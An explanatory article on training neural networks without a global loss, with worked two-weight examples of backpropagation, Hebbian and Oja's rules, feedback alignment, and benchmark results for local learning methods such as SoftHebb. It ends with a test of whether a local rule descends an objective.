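# Steering and verifying neural networks trained without a global loss

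## What a global loss does, and what it means to train without one

An artificial neural network is a system, usually a computer program, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output by passing numbers through many simple connected units. These units are called *neurons*, after the nerve cells that inspired them. Each connection between two neurons has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly the sending neuron affects the receiving one. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the connection's weight, adds up the products, and usually applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*, or activity. Neurons usually sit in *layers*, each taking its input from the layer before. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer is that layer's *representation* of the input.

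A neural network learns by changing its weights. A large language model has billions of them, too many to set by hand, so engineers need a rule for how each one should change. Nearly all current practice starts from a *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from what it should have been. A *global loss* is a single loss that is computed from the whole network's output and governs every weight. Some networks have no global loss and instead use a *local rule*, which changes each connection according to quantities available at that connection, neuron or layer.

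A loss measures the output against a standard, which can come from several places. In *supervised* learning, someone supplies the right answer, such as the label "cat" for a photograph of a cat. In *self-supervised* learning, the answer is already in the data, as when a language model reads part of a text and predicts the next word. In *unsupervised* learning, there are no answers, and the network learns regularities in its inputs, such as which features tend to occur together. These categories can overlap. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023), a review of theories of learning in the brain, describes a target that a system generates for itself as an internal teacher, which makes it a kind of supervision. The review also lists reward as a source of feedback, which measures how well the network did without giving the correct output. The source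 of the standard doesn't determine whether a network has a global loss, since engineers train networks on one global loss both with and without labels.

### Backpropagation in a network with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. The hidden activity is h = w₁x and the output is y = w₂h, with no nonlinear function at either neuron. If x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, then h = 0.5 and y = 1. If the target t is 2, this output is too low. A common loss is half the squared error, L = ½(y − t)², which is 0.5 here.

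The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight rises. One way to find it is to change each weight slightly and rerun the network. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the output to 1.02 and lowers the loss by about 0.02, to 0.4802. Dividing that drop by the 0.01 change in w₁ gives a gradient close to −2. But this method takes a separate run for every weight, so a network with a billion weights needs a billion runs per update.

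*Backpropagation* gets the same numbers in one sweep from the output back to the input:

1. At the output, the error is y − t = −1.
2. The gradient for w₂ is that error times the activity coming into w₂, or −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
3. To find the hidden neuron's share of the error, multiply the output error by the weight that connects the two neurons: −1 × 2 = −2.
4. The gradient for w₁ is the hidden neuron's error times its input: −2 × 1 = −2.

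*Gradient descent* then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.2 to 0.7 and w₂ rises by 0.05 to 2.05. The output is now 1.435 and the loss is about 0.16, less than a third of what it was.

Large networks are trained the same way. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) explains that each weight changes by an amount that depends on the activity of the neuron it comes from and the error term of the neuron it goes to. To get a hidden neuron's error term, the algorithm multiplies each error term in the layer above by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the neuron's activation function. Computing all the gradients takes about as much computation as one forward run, according to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*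 (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026), because the algorithm computes each neuron's error term once and reuses it for every weight leading into that neuron.

Backpropagation solves the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each weight contributed to the error. Whittington and Bogacz give the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault may lie in the connections that handle speech, those that handle vision, those in between, or all of them, and the wrong sound alone is not enough to tell which. The difficulty grows with depth, since an early neuron's effect on the output depends on everything downstream of it. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how researchers train different kinds of network, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) distinguish this *spatial* problem, across layers at one moment, from a *temporal* one, in which an activity or a weight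 affects outputs many steps later. For networks that run through time, engineers usually turn the temporal problem into the spatial one by treating each time step as another layer and running backpropagation through the whole stack.

### A Hebbian update on the same network

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together. Written as a formula, his rule changes the weight by the learning rate times the input times the receiving neuron's activity. In the example, w₁ changes by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05.

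That calculation doesn't use the target. If the target had been −2, the output would still be 1, but the loss would be 4.5 and backpropagation would decrease both weights. The Hebbian change would still be +0.05.

| | Target 2 | Target −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Change to w₁ by backpropagation | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Change to w₂ by backpropagation | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Loss after the backpropagation step | 0.16 | 1.65 |
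| Hebbian change to w₁ (w₂ fixed) | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Loss after the Hebbian step | 0.405 | 4.805 |

With a target of 2, the Hebbian step happens to move the output closer, but the rule doesn't use the target. Each further step multiplies w₁ by 1.1, so the output is 1.95 after seven steps and 2.14 after eight, and it keeps growing. Anyone who measured the network at step seven would wrongly conclude that it had learned the task. Oja's rule, a standard correction, stops the runaway growth, but it doesn't use the target either.

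In this example, the Hebbian update is local because it needs only the activity at the two ends of the connection. The backpropagation update for w₁ is not local, because it needs the value of w₂ and the error at the output, and neither is available at the connection from input to hidden neuron. Bredenberg and Savin call locality a slippery concept when applied to brains, because nobody has a full list of the signals that reach a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell acts on another. A chemical such as dopamine can spread a reward signal over a wide area, and a theory may let every synapse use that signal and still count as local. Engineers use the word even more loosely, as described below.

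### Three jobs of a global loss

A global loss defines the aim of training. For the two-weight network, the aim is to make y equal to t. For a language model in its first stage of training, it is to give high probability to the word that comes next. The loss formula may express poorly what the designers want, since a model that predicts text well will also predict the falsehoods that people write. But it is written down, so people can criticise it and change it.

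It also coordinates the layers. Go back to the target of 2 and turn w₂ from 2 into −2, leaving everything else alone. The output becomes −1, the output error −3 and the hidden neuron's error term +6, so backpropagation now lowers w₁ by 0.6 where before it raised it by 0.2. The input, the hidden activity and the target are all the same as before. What changed is the use that the next layer makes of the hidden activity, and the update to the first layer changed with it. The Hebbian update is +0.05 either way. In a deep network every layer's update depends like this on all the layers above it. The coordination is good only for small steps, because the gradient for each weight takes the others as fixed while in fact they all move together. (In the first example the gradient predicted a loss of 0.075 after one step and the true figure was 0.16.)

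The loss also lets engineers monitor training. They track it during a run and compare runs by its final value, usually on *validation* data that they keep out of training. In a typical case, *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) compares several optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, after tuning each one by its final validation loss. On a small language model, the paper's new method ended at 3.1945 and an existing one, Muon, at 3.1980, while repeated runs of the same method varied by about 0.0005. A gap of a tenth of one percent is enough to rank the two methods because every run is measured by the same quantity, and because training is meant to reduce that quantity. Engineers can learn little from a low loss about how a network arrives at its outputs, but if the loss stops falling or shoots upward, they can see that something is wrong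 while there is time to act.

### Three kinds of training without ordinary backpropagation

The terms "local" and "biologically plausible" learning, which writers often apply to every alternative to backpropagation, cover three situations that differ a good deal in which of these jobs still get done.

Some rules, such as plain Hebbian learning, have no stated objective. Another example is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which biologists have measured in real synapses. The connection strengthens if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving one, within about 20 milliseconds, and weakens if the order is reversed. With these rules, there is no written aim, nothing adjusts one layer to suit the next, and there is no number whose fall would indicate progress. Such rules can still be useful. Bredenberg and Savin point to the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which Hebbian learning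 creates stable patterns of activity that the network settles into when given a fragment of one. They write that the benefit comes from those stable patterns rather than from directly minimising an objective.

However, mathematicians can sometimes find a score that such a rule happens to improve. Montanari and colleagues show that the Hebbian rule performs gradient descent on a simple energy function, which falls as neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. The function contains no target, so lowering it is not evidence of progress on any task. Researchers can test a Hebbian network from outside, for example by training a *readout*, a simple map from its representation to an answer. But any improvement in the test score is a by-product of the rule, which keeps operating unchanged if the score gets worse.

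In other networks, each layer, block or neuron has its own objective. Examples include Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, which scores each layer separately on real and false data, and most of what engineers call local learning. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) describes the field as replacing a single global objective with local training signals. In the common "greedy" version, described in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), engineers cut the network into blocks and give each block a small extra output, called an auxiliary head, with its own loss. Each block passes its activity to the next, but no gradient passes back, which is called *gradient isolation*. Training within a block may still use ordinary backpropagation, so learning is local to each block rather than to each connection.

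Without a global loss, each part of the network has a written objective that a person can read, but the network as a whole has none. Coordination between the parts suffers most. Suppose the hidden neuron in the two-weight network has its own loss, ½(h − 2)², so that it is trained to match the target directly. Gradient descent takes w₁ to 2 and that local loss to zero. But if w₂ stays at 2, the network's output is now 4 and the loss at the output is 2, four times what it was at the start. If w₂ also learns, on its own loss, it can fall to 1 and correct the output. The later layer therefore adapts to the earlier one, but never the reverse. That is harmless here, but it becomes a problem when an early layer discards information that its own objective does not reward but a later layer needs.

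Training without a global loss also replaces the single measure of progress with a separate loss for each block. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* uses these losses to check whether each successive block improves on the representation it receives. Where the last block trains on the real task, its loss still measures the output of the whole network, but it no longer measures what the earlier blocks are learning to do.

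The remaining kind of training keeps a global loss but estimates its gradient more locally. Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights that carried the activity forward, and brains have no known way to keep separate forward and backward connections matched. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) found in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that the match is unnecessary. Their method, *feedback alignment*, sends the error back through fixed random weights.

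The two-weight network can still learn with arbitrary feedback because its forward weights can adapt to it. In this version, a fixed feedback weight b replaces the 2 in step 3 above. If b is 1, the hidden neuron's error term is −1 instead of −2, so w₁ moves in the right direction at half the speed. If b is −1, w₁ moves the wrong way, and with small steps the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 6.8. Meanwhile w₁ turns negative, which reverses the sign of the hidden activity and makes w₂ fall until it is negative too. From then on b and w₂ have the same sign, the loss drops, and the network ends with w₁ near −2.43, w₂ near −0.82 and an output of 2.

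Bredenberg and Savin state the general condition for any update to lower a loss. If the products of each weight's change and that weight's gradient add up to a negative number, a small enough step reduces the loss. Feedback alignment meets this condition from the start with b = 1, but only later with b = −1. The Hebbian step meets it when the target is 2 but fails it when the target is −2, so its success was luck.

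This kind of training keeps the global objective and the means of measuring progress towards it, but it coordinates the weight updates less exactly, by an amount that varies with the method. In the figures Al Mubasher and Awad collect for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, plain feedback alignment reached roughly a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. A variant called Weight Mirror, in which the feedback weights learn to resemble the forward ones, had an error rate of 23.4 percent, against 22.9 for backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding, which carry the error through the network's own activity, also belong in this category. Montanari and colleagues remark that equilibrium propagation and backpropagation differ less in what they optimise than in how they obtain the gradient.

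Speed is a separate limit. *SpatialPC* (2026) points out that if information can move only one layer at a time, the first layer in a chain of L layers is L − 1 exchanges away from the loss. The paper adds that credit is not guaranteed to be accurate when it arrives.

| Kind of training | Aim | Coordination of layers | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated objective (Hebbian rules) | Lost | Lost | Lost |
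| An objective for each part (greedy blocks) | Kept for each part, lost for the whole | Mostly lost: later parts adapt to earlier ones only | One per part; the last may still measure the output |
| Local estimate of a global gradient (feedback alignment) | Kept | Weakened | Kept |

A few methods sit awkwardly in this scheme, and they help to show that "without backpropagation" and "without a global loss" are different descriptions. Evolution strategies try out random changes to the weights and keep to the directions that lower the loss. They use a global loss and no backpropagation, at the price, as Bergmeister, Lal and colleagues (2026), in *A Projection-Based Framework for Gradient-Free and Parallel Learning*, note, of a great many trials. Their own method drops the descent altogether. It treats every elementary operation in the network as a constraint, adds the constraint that the output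 must match the target, and adjusts the values nearby until all the constraints hold at once. Each adjustment is local, yet the authors prove that any exact solution also minimises the ordinary global loss. (For realistic networks they have no guarantee of reaching one.)

*A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) moves the global objective from training the network to designing the learning rule. The method writes each layer's loss as a sum of simple products of locally available quantities, then learns the coefficients so that the resulting local updates together serve a global goal. Because the finished rule is local, someone who looked only at the rule could miss that a global aim had shaped it.

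### Why anyone trains this way

One motive for training without a global loss is to understand brains. Whittington and Bogacz list three reasons to doubt that the brain runs textbook backpropagation. First, a synapse changes in response to signals present at that synapse, while backpropagation requires error terms that depend on everything downstream. Second, the brain would need to send errors backward with the same weights that it uses to send activity forward. Third, real neurons send discrete spikes, which lack the smooth slope that backpropagation uses. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe also observe, in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, that much of the evidence for a resemblance between artificial networks and brains comes from networks trained with one particular rule. This makes it hard to tell what part the rule plays in the resemblance.

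Neuroscientists disagree about which of the three kinds of training the brain is closest to. Whittington and Bogacz review models in which simple synaptic rules approximate backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* supports the hypothesis that the brain does something similar, citing cells recorded in humans, monkeys, mice and birds that respond to mismatches. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, propose instead that the brain has many cost functions, which differ between areas and over development. Bredenberg and Savin similarly suggest that the brain may be a collection of systems whose goals only partly overlap, and warn that improving one could easily harm another. The mismatch cells show that brains compute errors of some kind, but they do not settle the disagreement,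 because a brain with many local objectives would need error signals too.

Hardware is another motive. Most computers move data back and forth between memory and processor, which takes time and energy. *Neuromorphic* chips, modelled on nervous systems, store each connection's state next to the circuit that uses it. Analog devices use a physical process, such as light passing through a material, to do the arithmetic. Backpropagation suits both kinds of hardware poorly, but a local rule suits them well because everything it needs is already in place. To run backpropagation for an analog device, engineers usually build a *digital twin*, a software model of the device, and compute gradients through that. According to *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026), small mismatches between twin and device can compound from layer to layer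 until training becomes unstable. The approach also limits the device to a size that an ordinary computer can simulate. Local rules have not yet fulfilled their promise for hardware. Al Mubasher and Awad report that engineers still train large networks for neuromorphic chips on conventional processors, using a method closely related to backpropagation, and then copy the result to the chip.

Another reason to train without a global loss is to reduce memory use and communication in ordinary data centres. Backpropagation has to keep the activity of every layer until the backward pass reaches it, and no layer can update before the layers above it have finished, a constraint called *update locking*. With local losses, a block can update and free its memory immediately. Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu (2026), in *LocalProp*, report good results on image tasks with a fraction of the usual peak memory.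 They could also trade memory for accuracy by varying how many blocks share a gradient. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* addresses a more distributed setting, in which many machines with little memory and slow links between them train one language model together.

Developers train the leading AI systems by backpropagation, which *SOLO* (2026), a paper on pretraining billion-parameter language models with local losses, calls both the engine and the bottleneck of the field. Of the 32 representative combinations of network and training method that Al Mubasher and Awad sorted, 16 used the exact gradient of a global loss, seven used an approximate or indirect one, and nine used neither. These counts describe their selection, not the whole field, but they also found that the largest demonstrations all use backpropagation or a close relative. In 2024, *Training of Physical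 Neural Networks*, by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, had reached the same conclusion for analog devices, where no method had matched backpropagation's scale and performance. Hardware may explain part of backpropagation's lead, because the processors that dominate AI are very good at its large, synchronised matrix multiplications and poor at the small, scattered updates that many local rules need.

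For now, the subject concerns brains, experimental hardware and a small but growing body of work on conventional networks. But if local training spreads, people will lose some of what a global loss provides, which raises three questions. What goals does such a network learn when no single number defines them? What can its designers change to give it different goals? And how would anyone know whether they had succeeded?

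## What a neuron learns from a local rule alone

Baldi and Sadowski (2015) point out in *A Theory of Local Learning* that Hebb's 1949 book states his proposal in words, without an equation. The usual formula for the change in a weight is ηxy, where η is the learning rate, x the input and y the output. If a neuron's output is the weighted sum of its inputs, the length of its weight vector never shrinks under this rule. A short proof in lecture slides from MIT shows that the squared length changes at a rate of 2ηy², which is positive whenever the output is nonzero.

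Baldi and Sadowski also calculate how fast the weights grow. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each pass through the data multiplies a weight by 1 + ησ², where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the weight's input. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight grows by 4 percent per pass if its input has variance 4, and by 1 percent if its input has variance 1. After 100 passes, the first weight has grown to about 50 times its starting size and the second to less than three times. So Hebb's rule already favours the input that varies most, but the weights never stop growing.

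### Oja's rule

The obvious repair is to shrink the weights back to length 1 after every Hebbian step. But to do that, each connection would need to know all the neuron's other weights. The Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja found a way around this, which takes a few lines to derive:

1. Start with weights of length 1 and take a Hebbian step, to w + ηxy.
2. The new squared length is 1 + 2ηy², plus a term in η² that is negligible when η is small. The new length is therefore about 1 + ηy².
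3. Dividing by 1 + ηy² is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − ηy².
4. Multiply out and drop the terms in η² again. The result is w + ηxy − ηy²w.

The change in w is therefore ηy(x − yw). Each connection now needs only its own input, its own weight and the neuron's output.

In the two-weight network above, the input is always 1, so Oja's rule changes w₁ by ηw₁(1 − w₁²). w₁ rises from 0.5 and stops at 1. With w₂ fixed at 2, the output is then 2, which happens to be the target. If the target had been −2, w₁ would still have stopped at 1, with a loss of 8.

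When a neuron has several independent inputs that average zero, the rule also selects the one that varies most. The average change in a weight w is ηw(σ² − V), where σ² is the variance of that weight's input and V is the variance of the neuron's output. A weight therefore grows if its input varies more than the output and shrinks if its input varies less. When the weight vector has length 1, V is a weighted average of the input variances, so the largest input variance exceeds V until all the other weights have fallen to zero.

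Real inputs are usually correlated, and then the neuron settles on a combination of them. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, which statisticians call the first principal component, as Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, showed. (Whether the rule gets there by following the gradient of some objective is a separate question.)

### Brightness and shape

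Suppose a designer wants a neuron to respond to the shape of an object in a picture. The neuron has two independent inputs, each with mean zero. One measures brightness, which the designer doesn't care about, and has variance 4. The other measures shape and has variance 1.

The neuron starts with a weight of 0.6 on brightness and 0.8 on shape, so it initially favors shape, as it should. Its output variance is 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 2.08. The variance of brightness (4) is above this and the variance of shape (1) is below it, so the weight on brightness rises and the weight on shape falls. At a learning rate of 0.01, after 100 average steps the weight on brightness is about 0.998 and the weight on shape is below 0.07, so the neuron now responds almost entirely to brightness.

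If the designer multiplies the shape input by 3 and starts again from the same weights, that input's variance is 9, the output variance is 7.2, and the weights move the other way. After 100 steps, the weight on brightness is below 0.01. The designer got the desired result by changing the scale of one input, while keeping the same learning rule.

This kind of steering has an abrupt threshold. If shape is multiplied by 1.9, its variance is 3.61, still below brightness's 4, and the neuron eventually responds to brightness alone. At exactly 2 the variances tie, and the neuron learns a mixture that depends on its starting weights and the order of the examples. Engineers often rescale all their inputs to variance 1, which here would remove the bias towards brightness but create the same tie, leaving the result to chance.

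Selecting the training data has the same effect as rescaling. If the designer takes all the pictures under the same lamp, the variance of brightness might drop to 0.25, and the neuron learns shape instead. But if the rule keeps running once the network is in use, and the lighting varies as before, the neuron will drift back to responding to brightness. To prevent this, the designer has to freeze the weights or keep controlling the inputs.

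Correlation between inputs makes steering less precise. If brightness and shape have a covariance of 1, with the original variances, the neuron settles on weights of about 0.96 for brightness and 0.29 for shape. After the designer multiplies shape by 3, the weights are 0.42 and 0.91. Shape now dominates, but brightness still has a substantial weight. The example also assumes that a separate shape input exists. A neuron connected to raw pixels has no such input to multiply, so someone first has to build a filter that responds to shape.

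### How several neurons learn different things

Ten neurons that apply Oja's rule to the same inputs all learn the same direction, up to sign. A useful layer therefore needs something that makes its neurons learn different directions.

*Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network* (Sanger, 1989) orders the neurons so that they learn the principal components in decreasing order of variance. The first neuron follows Oja's rule. The second applies the same rule to what remains of the input after subtracting the first neuron's contribution, so its weight change is ηy₂(x − y₁w₁ − y₂w₂). The third learns from what remains after subtracting the contributions of the first two, and so on.

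*Neural networks, principal components, and subspaces* (Oja, 1989) describes a closely related rule that does not order the neurons. Every neuron learns from the same remainder, which is the input minus the contributions of the whole layer. Together the neurons cover the same directions as those trained with Sanger's rule, but a single neuron can learn any mixture of them.

Both rules are less local than Oja's original, because updating a connection requires information about the contributions of other neurons. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) suggest how a brain might obtain this information for the unordered rule. The quantity to subtract depends only on the sending cell's outgoing connections and the activity of the cells they reach, so the sending cell could in principle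 compute it and broadcast it to all its synapses.

In *winner-take-all* learning, only the neuron in a layer that responds most strongly to an input moves its weights towards that input. Over time, each neuron's weights settle near the centre of the group of inputs to which it responds most strongly, so the layer sorts its inputs into types.

*Anti-Hebbian* learning reverses the sign of Hebb's rule, usually on the connections between neurons in the same layer. When two neurons are active together, the connection between them becomes more inhibitory, which pushes each to respond to something the other doesn't. The reversed rule fails when it is the only rule applied to a neuron's ordinary inputs, because all the weights then tend to zero, as Baldi and Sadowski show.

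| Method | What two neurons learn from brightness (variance 4) and shape (variance 1) |
|---|---|
| Oja's rule in each neuron | Brightness, twice |
| Sanger's rule | Brightness in the first neuron, shape in the second |
| Oja's rule for a whole layer | Two mixtures from which both can be recovered |
| Winner-take-all | Most likely one neuron for bright pictures and one for dark |
| Anti-Hebbian links | Two uncorrelated outputs, which may still be mixtures |

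These differences matter to anyone inspecting the network's neurons. Under Oja's rule for a whole layer, two neurons may have weights of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Neither responds to shape alone, but 0.8 times the first output plus 0.6 times the second gives shape exactly. A person examining one neuron at a time would therefore miss shape information that a readout could use. Decorrelation doesn't solve this, because a neuron with weights of (0.6, 0.8) is almost perfectly uncorrelated with one whose weights are (0.32, −0.95), yet both respond to a mixture of features.

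What Sanger's rule keeps also depends on the number of neurons. With two neurons, it keeps shape even though brightness varies more. With a hundred inputs and ten neurons, it keeps only the ten directions of greatest variance, so the layers above receive no information about directions with less variance.

### Stacking the layers

Baldi and Sadowski studied stacks of layers like these. In what they call deep local learning, each hidden layer learns from its own inputs and outputs, and only the top layer has access to the targets. They argue that in most cases such a network can't reach the best weights for a task. The gradient for a hidden weight is the average product of the activity coming into the connection and an error term that depends on the target. This average must be zero at the best weights, so the best weights generally depend on the targets. But the hidden weights in deep local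 learning depend only on the inputs, so changing the labels doesn't change them.

The authors call the argument correct "at a level that would satisfy a physicist", since "in most cases" leaves out some easy exceptions. They also show that small tests can give false hope. Two-layer networks that used Hebb's or Oja's rule in the lower layer and labels only in the top one learned all 256 yes-or-no functions of three inputs, while single-layer networks learned 104. A function counted as learned if one random starting point succeeded. The authors report that the same approach failed on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with every rule they tried, and they conclude that such attempts are bound to fail.

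The theorem has held up better than that prediction. *SoftHebb* (2021) introduced a softer form of competition, and a network with one such hidden layer and a second layer trained on labels reached 97.8 percent accuracy on MNIST. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) stacked such layers and reached 99.35 percent, against 99.45 percent for backpropagation in the same network. These hidden weights may well not be optimal, but they lose little accuracy on MNIST.

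In SoftHebb every neuron gets a share of each example. If three neurons have weighted sums of 2, 1 and 0, their shares at the standard setting are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each neuron's update is Oja's rule with the share replacing the output at the front of the formula, so the change in w is η times the share times (x − uw), where u is the neuron's weighted sum. Journé and colleagues added anti-Hebbian learning, this time on the input weights, so only the most active neuron moves towards the input and all the others move away from it.

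Adding a second layer initially reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one fully connected SoftHebb layer reached 43.9 percent and two reached only 32.9. The researchers largely solved this by switching to convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the picture and the same weights apply to every patch. Each layer halved the resolution and had four times as many neurons as the one before. When the number of neurons grew by less than this, extra layers helped less.

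Three such hidden layers reached 80.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 84.0 for the same network trained by backpropagation. Each layer learned from unlabelled pictures and then stayed frozen while the next one learned, and the whole stack used only one pass through the training set. Only the final linear readout learned from labels, over 50 passes. The labels also had some indirect influence, because the researchers found the best setting for the softness of the competition by measuring accuracy.

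The type of competition made a large difference. With one hidden layer, SoftHebb reached 71.1 percent, strict winner-take-all reached 62.7, and untrained random weights reached 63.9. Strict winner-take-all had therefore learned features slightly worse than random ones. This shows that under a local rule, weights can change and settle without improving the network's performance on the task.

SoftHebb reached 76.2 percent accuracy on STL-10, which has many unlabelled pictures and few labelled ones. Backpropagation reached 74.5 percent, but it was trained only on the labelled pictures. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, SoftHebb reached 27.3 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for random weights and 76.5 percent for a much larger network trained by backpropagation without labels.

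Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, reached almost the same score with a different method. Their system is based on VisNet, an older model of the visual cortex. It starts with fixed filters that pick out colour contrasts and edges at several scales. These are followed by four competitive layers, a side branch that emphasises striking parts of the picture, and a memory whose output feeds back for a second pass. A mixture of local rules trains about 1.2 million weights over 300 passes. One of these rules, the "free-energy" rule, is Oja's rule for a whole layer with some weight decay added.

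| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filters, all other weights random | 61.4% | 29.7% |
| Simpler network with Hebbian learning only | 71.0% | 38.2% |
| Full system | 80.1% | 47.6% |
| Full system, with gradients from the readout allowed in | 83.4% | 51.8% |
| Ordinary network of the same size, backpropagation | 85.8% | 55.1% |

In the first three rows, the researchers used labels to train only the linear readout. They also used labelled validation images to choose the rules and settings, so they acknowledge that the process as a whole depended on labels.

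Some of the improvement came from the inputs. Adding fixed filters for more scales raised the Hebbian-only network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.0 to 75.3 percent, with no change to the learning rule. This illustrates the brightness and shape lesson in a realistic setting, where a designer steers the network by choosing which inputs the learning neurons receive.

The evidence on decorrelation is less clear. Removing the anti-Hebbian rule from the full system lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, more than removing any other part. The explanation given is that without it neurons tend to converge on the same dominant feature. Removing the free-energy rule as well lowered accuracy to 71.6 percent. But when the system was built up piece by piece, a network with neither rule reached 79.0 percent, and adding both brought only another 0.4 points. The two networks without these rules differ mainly in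 the side branch and one minor rule, so the 7.4-point gap between them is hard to explain. Decorrelation probably helps, but 5.5 points is an unreliable estimate of how much.

Inoue and colleagues tested local learning further from the raw data. They took video clips with sound, ran them through large pretrained networks, and used the resulting representations as inputs to one or five Hebbian layers. The rule was again Oja's for a whole layer, with the added constraint that no weight could be negative. They compared it with backpropagation and with target propagation, which gives each layer a target of its own, worked out from the layers above. To match the sparse wiring of the cortex, they removed about 90 percent of the connections in each trained network. Accuracy is for one hidden layer and then for five:

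| Training of the hidden layers | AVE (28 classes) | Kinetics-Sounds (30) | VGGSound100 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, all connections kept | 64.1 / 62.5 | 63.9 / 61.5 | 62.8 / 62.7 |
| Backpropagation, pruned | 65.7 / 54.2 | 54.3 / 62.0 | 62.8 / 59.1 |
| Target propagation, pruned | 66.5 / 52.9 | 68.9 / 63.8 | 62.7 / 57.2 |
| Constrained Hebbian, pruned | 58.7 / 58.9 | 61.2 / 60.1 | 60.7 / 56.9 |

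At five layers, the Hebbian network's best result against backpropagation is on AVE, but that advantage disappears if the backpropagation network isn't pruned. Its clearer advantage is compactness. The researchers measured how much information the readout kept about the hidden activity for each unit of information about the class. With five layers on VGGSound100, this ratio was 21 for the Hebbian network, 101 for target propagation and 189 for pruned backpropagation. A compact code takes fewer resources to maintain, which was the point of the study, but it leaves less information for later uses that nobody anticipated.

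The Hebbian layers, unlike the readout, were trained without labels, but labels still helped determine which inputs those layers received, because the training batches held equal numbers of examples from each class. The pretrained networks had also already extracted most of the useful features. On raw MNIST pixels, the Hebbian network reached 91.7 percent and pruned backpropagation reached 96.5 percent.

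The older rules were competitive here. On VGGSound100, without pruning, Sanger's rule reached 62.0 percent and Oja's original rule for a whole layer reached 61.3 percent. An exact calculation of the principal components, with no neural learning, reached 67.8 percent, though it kept far more information about the input. In theory, Oja's rule finds the same directions as that calculation, so the gap probably comes from incomplete convergence or the scaling of the outputs.

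Unlike in SoftHebb, adding layers did not help. Inoue and colleagues attribute this to each layer performing something close to another principal component analysis, and to the ban on negative weights, which limits what the layers can compute. Repeating such an analysis on its own output finds nothing new, whereas each SoftHebb layer covers a wider patch of the picture than the last and has more neurons to describe it. With ten hidden layers, accuracy on VGGSound100 fell to between 7 and 10 percent. The team blames this drop on combining depth with a readout that compresses its input, since earlier work with a related rule had reached ten layers without compression.

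## Whether a local rule has an objective

Hebb's rule and Oja's rule don't specify an objective, but a local rule may still descend one that a mathematician can write down afterwards. If such a function exists, learning can settle only at its low points, and a designer who wants to influence the network can work out where those are and how to move them. Otherwise, the designer has to follow the weights themselves, which may never settle.

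### The symmetry test

A learning rule gives each weight a rate of change that depends on the current weights. Suppose those rates are the downhill slopes of some smooth function. Then raising w₁ slightly must alter the rate of w₂ by exactly as much as raising w₂ alters the rate of w₁, because both effects are the same second derivative of the function. With many weights, one can write all these effects in a square table, the *Jacobian matrix*. A rule descends an objective only if this matrix is symmetric about its diagonal at every setting of the weights. (If it is symmetric everywhere, an objective also exists.)

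Backpropagation in the two-weight network passes the test. With an input of 1 and a target t, it changes w₁ at the rate w₂(t − w₁w₂) and w₂ at the rate w₁(t − w₁w₂), so each weight's effect on the other's rate is t − 2w₁w₂. Hebb's rule in a single linear neuron also passes, because the effect of one weight on another's average rate is the covariance of their two inputs, which is the same in both directions. The rule descends minus half the output variance, which has no minimum, so the weights grow forever.

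A rule without an objective may still have a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling until the weights come to rest. This is often enough to predict where learning ends. Any rule that descends an objective has a Lyapunov function, namely the objective itself. Suppose instead that w₁ changes at the rate −w₁ + w₂ and w₂ at the rate −w₁ − w₂. The cross-effects are +1 and −1, so the rule fails the symmetry test and has no objective. But the squared distance from zero is a Lyapunov function, because it falls until the weights reach zero. The weights spiral inwards, and descending an objective could not produce the rotational part of that motion.

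### Oja's rule as a test case

The neuron's weight on brightness is p and its weight on shape is q. Brightness has variance 4 and shape has variance 1, so the output variance V is 4p² + q². Leaving out the learning rate, Oja's rule on average changes p at the rate p(4 − V) and q at the rate q(1 − V). The derivative of p's rate with respect to q is −2pq, and the derivative of q's rate with respect to p is −8pq. At the starting weights of 0.6 and 0.8, they are −0.96 and −3.84. Because these derivatives differ, Oja's rule isn't gradient descent on any function of the two weights.

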